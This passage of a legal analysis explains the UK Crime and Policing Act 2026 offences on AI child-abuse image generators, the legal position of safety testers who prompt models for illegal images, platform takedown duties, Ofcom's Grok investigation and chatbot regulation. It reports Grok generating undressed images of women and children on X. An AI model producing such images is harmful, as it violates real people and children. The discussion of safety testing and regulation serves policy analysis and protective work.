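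Section 75 of the 2026 Act extends the manual offence to guidance about creating any CSA image. Section 76 creates a separate Scottish offence that explicitly covers guidance on making or supplying a CSA image-generator. The English wording does not mention image-generators in the same way, though a guide to building one would usually also be a guide to creating the images.

The maximum sentence for possessing a manual is three years. A defendant who proves a legitimate reason for having it is not guilty, so a researcher studying offenders' methods may have a defence. That defence does not cover the tool the manual describes. A researcher who kept the tool would have to show that the purpose was to prevent or investigate crime.

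### Running a service for abusers

Section 77 is aimed at the people behind websites and forums where offenders meet. Under it, a person commits an offence if they provide, maintain, administer or moderate an internet service, or facilitate the sharing of content on one, intending to facilitate child sexual exploitation and abuse. The maximum sentence is ten years. According to the factsheet, the offence could cover, for example, writing code for such a site.

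Prosecutors already charge the operators of these sites, usually with indecent image offences under the 1978 Act. The government argues that a specific offence will let them bring charges that match the seriousness of the conduct. Its maximum sentence is no higher than for distributing an image, so the main practical gain is that prosecutors can build a case on a moderator's role and intention without linking that person to particular images.

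The need to prove intention also limits the offence. The model-hosting site that ignores the charity's warning may be guilty under section 46A, but its inaction alone would not prove that it meant to facilitate abuse. According to the factsheet, a provider is not criminally responsible under section 77 when users abuse its service without its knowledge or intention.

Section 77 applies to UK nationals and UK companies wherever they act. It also applies to people living in the UK if what they did abroad was a crime there, and to people who moved to the UK afterwards. Company officers who consent to or connive in an offence are liable in the same way as under section 46C.

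### Testing whether a model can produce illegal images

A responsible developer will want to check before release whether its model can generate child abuse images, and the obvious test is to prompt it for one. If the safeguards fail, the tester has made an indecent pseudo-photograph, an offence with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. The tester runs some risk even if the model refuses, because attempting to make such an image can also be a crime.

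The 1978 Act has a defence for making an image when that is necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A developer could argue that safety testing prevents crime, but its staff would depend on a court agreeing that the test was necessary. Few companies would want to run thousands of tests on that basis. Staff at the model-hosting site have a similar problem. They cannot safely run a suspicious file to check it, so they must judge it from the uploader's description and messages.

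Sections 111 and 112 of the 2026 Act let ministers authorise testers through regulations. Briefly's *Tech companies and UK child safety agencies to test AI tools' ability* describes a plan to let designated AI companies and child safety organisations examine models and check their safeguards. According to the factsheet, ministers can permit organisations to possess CSA image-generators, for example to learn what the models can do and so prevent future crime.

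The power to make these regulations came into force automatically on 29 June 2026, two months after the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* passed, under the Act's commencement section. It is unclear whether ministers have used it. Until they do, a company that tests in this way can rely only on the existing defences.

The scheme permits testing but does not require it. The argument for starting with permission is that companies need a legal defence before anyone could reasonably order them to test, because otherwise their staff would have to risk prosecution. Limiting permission to designated bodies also keeps down the number of people who create and handle illegal images.

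Voluntary testing is weak because careful companies are the most likely to volunteer. A developer that expects poor results can decline to test, and permission to test does not require anyone to fix the problems they find. The IWF wants a law requiring companies to build AI systems that cannot produce child sexual abuse material. Its head of policy, Hannah Swirsky, said that technology companies have a responsibility to make tools that nobody can misuse in this way, according to bdnews24.

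That demand is stronger than compulsory testing, and it would be hard to meet for models that anyone can download. An offender could later adapt such a model even if it had passed every test at release. The developer could not undo the change, so the law would have to deal with the offender through section 46A.

### Which of the offences are in force

On 25 August 2026 the official text of the Act still marked sections 72 to 80 as prospective, meaning they had no legal effect. The tool offence can start at different times in different parts of the UK, because the Home Secretary sets the date for England and Wales, the Department of Justice sets it for Northern Ireland, and the Scottish Ministers set it for Scotland.

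Ministers have since made two further sets of commencement regulations, around the start of September, and IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026) reported that new pornography offences began on 6 November. It is unclear whether sections 72, 75 and 77 are also in force. Scotland's first commencement regulations, published on 26 November, cover two unrelated sections but not the tool and manual offences.

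Public statements do not reliably show whether the offences are in force. A government spokesperson said in October that the authorities had banned AI models used to generate abuse images, InternetUA reported, but ministers often describe a law this way once Parliament has passed it. The law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 seven key policing changes now in force* lists offences on "image generators" among the changes in force. That description fits the nudification-tool offence, which took effect on 29 June.

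The start date will matter less for possession than for the other acts. Someone who adapts a model before section 46A takes effect cannot be guilty of adapting it, but if they still have the model when the section takes effect, they are guilty of possessing it from that day, unless they have a defence.

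## How the offences change platform duties and Ofcom's enforcement

A new offence changes platforms' duties only through the Online Safety Act. The change is greatest if the offence is added to the Act's lists of priority offences, because platforms must then work to prevent it as well as respond to reports.

### Which offences are on the priority lists

| Offence | Priority offence? |
|---|---|
| Making, sharing or possessing CSAM | Yes, since October 2023 |
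| Sharing an intimate image, real or fake (section 66B) | Yes, since December 2024 |
| Creating or requesting a deepfake of an adult (sections 66E and 66F) | Yes, probably since 29 June 2026 |
| Making or supplying a nudification tool (section 66I) | Apparently not |
| Making, possessing or supplying a CSA image-generator (section 46A) | Apparently not |

Ministers added the sharing offence to Schedule 7 through regulations made in November 2024 (available on BAILII). In early 2026 the technology secretary said that the creating and requesting offences would follow "in due course", Osborne Clarke reported. On 27 May, Osborne Clarke's *Digital regulation* (2026) described both as priority offences.

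The exact start date is less clear, because law firms sometimes describe a change as made once Parliament has passed it. The listing probably comes from Schedule 13 to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which amends several other Acts. Ministers brought part of that schedule into force on 29 June, but most of it was not in force over the summer.

Sections 72 and 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* create the tool offences but do not add them to the priority lists. Sections 104 and 106 add new pornography offences to those lists, so Parliament could easily have added the tool offences too.

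The omission may matter less for child abuse tools, because Schedule 6 to the *Online Safety Act 2023* also covers encouraging or assisting someone to make an indecent image of a child. A model adapted for that purpose and uploaded by a user could therefore be priority illegal content even though section 46A is not on the list. Schedule 6 already includes the paedophile manual offence, so it should automatically cover guides to generating abuse images once the wider version of that offence takes effect.

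### Images and tools that never reach a platform

A man who makes a nude deepfake of his colleague and keeps it on his phone has committed a crime, but there may be no platform with a duty to act. If he made the image with software on his own computer, no user-to-user service was involved, because the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines one as a service where users can encounter other users' content. If he posts the image, the sharing offence already makes it priority illegal content, so the creation offence adds little to the platform's duties.

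The creation offence matters more when the platform provides the image generator. A user-to-user service must reduce the risk of people using it to commit a priority offence. That duty arguably requires a social network to stop users making deepfakes with its built-in tools, even if they never post the results. Ofcom may not read the duty that broadly, because it says the illegal content duties do not cover what a chatbot generates in a one-to-one conversation.

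Requests are simpler because the words of a post publicly asking for a nude image of a named woman can themselves amount to the requesting offence. The platform can then treat the post as illegal content before anyone has made the image.

A tool can be content if someone uploads it as a file, since the Act's definition of content includes data of any description. A nudification website that makes images for one customer at a time is a service rather than content, and the illegal content duties do not apply to it if its users cannot share anything with each other. Ofcom noted in January that it had fined one AI nudification site, but for not having robust age checks. Those checks keep children away from pornography but do not protect the women whose photographs adult customers upload.

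### The 48-hour takedown duty

Section 100 of the 2026 Act added a deadline to the older duty to remove illegal content swiftly. Since 29 June 2026, a user-to-user service must have proportionate systems designed to take down a reported intimate image as soon as reasonably practicable, and within 48 hours of receiving the report. Search services have the same deadline to stop people encountering the image in search results.

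The duty covers deepfakes because it depends on the sharing offence in section 66B, which also applies to images that merely appear to show someone. The duty does not cover threats to share an image. Section 66B is an offence only in England and Wales, but section 100 extends to the whole UK, so someone in Scotland should also be able to use the procedure.

A valid report must:

- declare that the content is an intimate image that someone has shared illegally;
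- declare that it comes from the person in the image or someone acting on their behalf;
- declare that the person reporting is acting in good faith and believes the report to be true;
- contain enough information for the provider to find the content;
- give contact details.

The government's March version did not include the good-faith declaration, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026). Parliament settled the wording in April. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records Levitt asking the Lords on 16 April to accept the Commons' text in place of their own amendments.

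Ministers can add requirements by regulations. The memorandum suggests they might ask for particular evidence if experience shows a need to balance quick protection for victims against fairness to providers and other users. They cannot use this power to change the deadline or the definition of an intimate image.

The 48-hour deadline does not apply if the provider considers that the content is not illegal intimate image content, for example because it believes the person shown agreed to the sharing. Nor does it apply if the provider considers that the report did not come from the person shown or someone acting for them. A stranger's report of a deepfake therefore does not trigger the deadline, but it can still make the provider aware of illegal content that it must remove swiftly.

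Providers must offer an expedited complaints procedure to a victim whose report fails. Section 100 does not give her a right to have Ofcom overrule the provider's decision. But a provider that regularly rejected genuine reports would find it hard to show that its systems were designed to remove these images.

The provider must also take down anything it identifies as "the same, or substantially the same" as the reported image, so a slightly cropped deepfake should still be removed. But this duty covers only the copies a provider identifies, and the section sets no standard for how hard it must look. A provider that never looks will therefore have no copies to remove under this duty. The pressure to search must come from the preventive duties for priority offences and from Ofcom's codes.

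Missing the deadline is not a crime. Before a platform that routinely leaves reported images up for weeks can commit an offence, Ofcom must issue a confirmation decision requiring it to remove images faster and designate that step as an "intimate image content requirement". The company commits an offence if it then fails to comply without a reasonable excuse. The same applies to steps that Ofcom orders because a provider failed to prevent people from encountering intimate images. An equivalent offence already existed for child sexual abuse content.

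### A register and automated matching

The takedown duty applies to each service separately, so a woman who finds the same deepfake on 20 websites has to send 20 reports. A new copy may appear on another site the next day.

The government plans a register of intimate images, which could reduce this work if platforms use it to recognise images that victims have already reported. The 2026 Act requires ministers to designate a registry and gives them further powers after an evaluation, according to the *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*. The section providing for the register took effect on 29 June, but most regulations on how it operates need approval from both Houses of Parliament. It is unclear whether ministers have designated a registry yet.

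Ofcom's work is further along on hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with those of known illegal images so that a platform can block a copy before anyone sees it. A 2025 consultation on extra safety measures covered the removal of intimate images (Ofcom, 2023, page last updated July 2026). Ofcom then brought its decision forward. SCL's *Ofcom sets out online safety priorities and roadmap* describes a plan to set a hash-matching standard in May 2026, and Osborne Clarke reported that month that Ofcom had announced the addition of hash matching to its illegal content codes.

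On 9 September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against intimate images and deepfakes. The measure is therefore no longer a proposal, though it is unclear exactly when it took effect. As with other measures in the codes, a provider can use a different method if it can justify doing so.

Ofcom said in January that its enforcement had led services used to distribute CSAM to adopt hash matching, and the regime is now extending such detection to pornography sites. The 2025 consultation also covered livestreaming and wider automated moderation. Platforms do not have to follow those proposals until Ofcom adopts them, and it is unclear how many it has adopted.

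Hash matching is of limited use against AI-generated images because it recognises only images already found and added to a database, and a person with a nudification tool can keep making new ones. It is most useful after a victim's first report, when it can stop other people from uploading the same image.

### The Grok investigation

In late 2025, reports emerged that people were using Grok, an AI chatbot integrated into X, to remove the clothes from photographs of women and children. The resulting images spread across X, according to Simmons & Simmons.

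Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting UK users. X met the deadline, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom set out to examine whether X had taken appropriate steps to prevent people from seeing illegal intimate images and CSAM, whether it had removed them swiftly, and whether it had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service. The last question could be important because giving X's users a tool that edits photographs of strangers is plausibly a significant change.

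By 15 January, X had told Ofcom it had introduced measures to prevent the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed this but continued its investigation, because the new measures did not settle whether X had already broken its duties.

Grok is available as a standalone service from the AI company xAI, as well as on X. On 3 February Ofcom said it was unable to investigate the creation of illegal images on the standalone service. If one man requests a fake nude of a woman by posting to Grok's account on X, and another requests the same image in a private chat on the standalone service, the illegal content duties cover only the image that appears on X.

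Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks for pornography. On the same day, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened its own investigation into both companies. It covers how they developed and deployed Grok, including whether they had safeguards against making harmful images from people's personal data. Data protection law may therefore apply to some conduct that the Online Safety Act does not cover.

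According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom also announced a "behavioural audit" on 17 February. Its researchers would use accounts and devices under Ofcom's control to test X and Grok on X directly during February and March.

In an update on 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the Grok case to X's duties on illegal content, including reporting and complaints. The update also covered a separate matter, X's first quarterly report on how it handles complaints about hate and terror content.

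Ofcom set aside its assessment of X's child-safety duties without making findings, although it may return to them. It explained why on its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had discovered that, in certain circumstances, accounts with no proof of age could still see pornography that X was supposed to restrict to adults, and X fixed the problem immediately after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom said the problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the case.

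At the start of December 2026 the investigation was still open, and Ofcom had promised another update before the end of the year. The case page showed no provisional notice of contravention, which Ofcom must issue before it can impose a fine.

X announced changes to Grok within ten days of Ofcom's first contact, but almost eleven months after opening the case, Ofcom had not decided whether X broke the law. Ofcom says in its defence that it must give the company a fair hearing if its decisions are to "stick". Meanwhile, other companies have no ruling on what they must do before adding an image generator to a social network. For the images that appeared in January, the case must rest on the older offences of sharing intimate images and making or distributing CSAM, because the creation offence and the 48-hour duty came later.

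### Chatbots outside the Act

A one-to-one chatbot that does not search the web and cannot generate pornography is outside the Online Safety Act. Even when a chatbot is within the Act, its provider may have no duties over a particular image. Ofcom says images a chatbot creates without searching the internet are generally covered only if they are pornographic or users can share them with each other on the service. If an image is pornographic but cannot be shared there, the provider must keep children from seeing it.

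Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers close this gap by adding section 216A to the Online Safety Act. Under the new section, the technology secretary can make regulations amending "any provision" of that Act to reduce risks to people in the UK from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. An AI service is any internet service that can generate content with AI, even if most of what it offers doesn't involve AI.

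The regulations could require chatbot providers to assess risks, prevent illegal content, handle complaints and report CSAM. Ministers could extend Ofcom's powers to investigate and fine to these companies, including foreign ones with UK links, and could exempt particular kinds of service. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* predicts that the power to make these regulations will bring many more chatbots into the regime, with penalties of up to 10% of global revenue.

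The creation offence is a priority offence, and ministers can regulate the use of AI services for priority offences. They could therefore require a company to prevent sexual deepfakes of adults without having to show that the pictures themselves are illegal. This matters because possessing such a deepfake is not a crime, so a company could argue that one in a private chat is not illegal content, even though the user committed an offence by creating it.

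Ministers have had the power since 29 April 2026, but they can use it only if both Houses approve draft regulations. It is unclear whether they have laid a draft. Section 249 requires them to report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they lay a draft first.

### The chatbot offence that the Lords supported

In March 2026 the House of Lords voted for a different approach, a criminal offence of creating or supplying chatbots that produce certain prohibited content. Wiggin and Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026 intimate image abuse and AI risks* both describe this offence as part of the 2026 Act.

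The Act does not support the two firms' accounts. Wiggin places a change to corporate criminal liability between the two chatbot measures. That change is section 250 of the Act. The regulation-making power comes shortly before it, but the chatbot offence does not follow it. Only general provisions do, such as those on commencement. The offence is also not among those on child abuse images, intimate images and pornography in sections 72 to 107. The two firms were probably describing the Bill as the Lords had amended it.

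A chatbot company can still commit other crimes, including the nudification-tool offence. Since 29 June, section 250 has made a company guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority, which makes prosecution easier. Some conduct that takes place entirely abroad is exempt.

The case for a chatbot offence is that police could act as soon as they had evidence, without waiting for Ofcom to finish an investigation and for the company to defy its decision. The prospect of a conviction might also make executives delay a product they would release if they risked only a fine. The slow progress of the Grok case strengthens the case for an offence, although a criminal investigation of a large technology company could take just as long.

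It would be difficult to decide which developers should be guilty of an offence. Almost any general-purpose model can produce something illegal if a user tries hard enough, so an offence based only on the output would criminalise careful developers too. If prosecutors had to prove that the company intended the output, the offence would not cover companies that did not bother to test their models. The government chose regulation instead, which avoids this problem because it can require every company to assess its risks before launch and can demand more from riskier services, but it has no effect until ministers make the regulations.

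The main objection to section 216A is that it gives ministers too much freedom. A critic quoted in Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* said the problem was "using these wide-ranging powers" to regulate AI. The government defended its power over takedown reports as narrow and unable to alter platforms' main duties, but section 216A allows ministers to rewrite those duties.

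Regulations must serve the purposes in section 216A and cannot change the Online Safety Act's definition of harm. Both Houses must approve them but normally cannot amend them. Rapid change in technology is a good reason to let ministers adjust the details, but a weaker reason to let them decide whether chatbots have any duties over illegal images, because Parliament could have imposed those duties in the 2026 Act.
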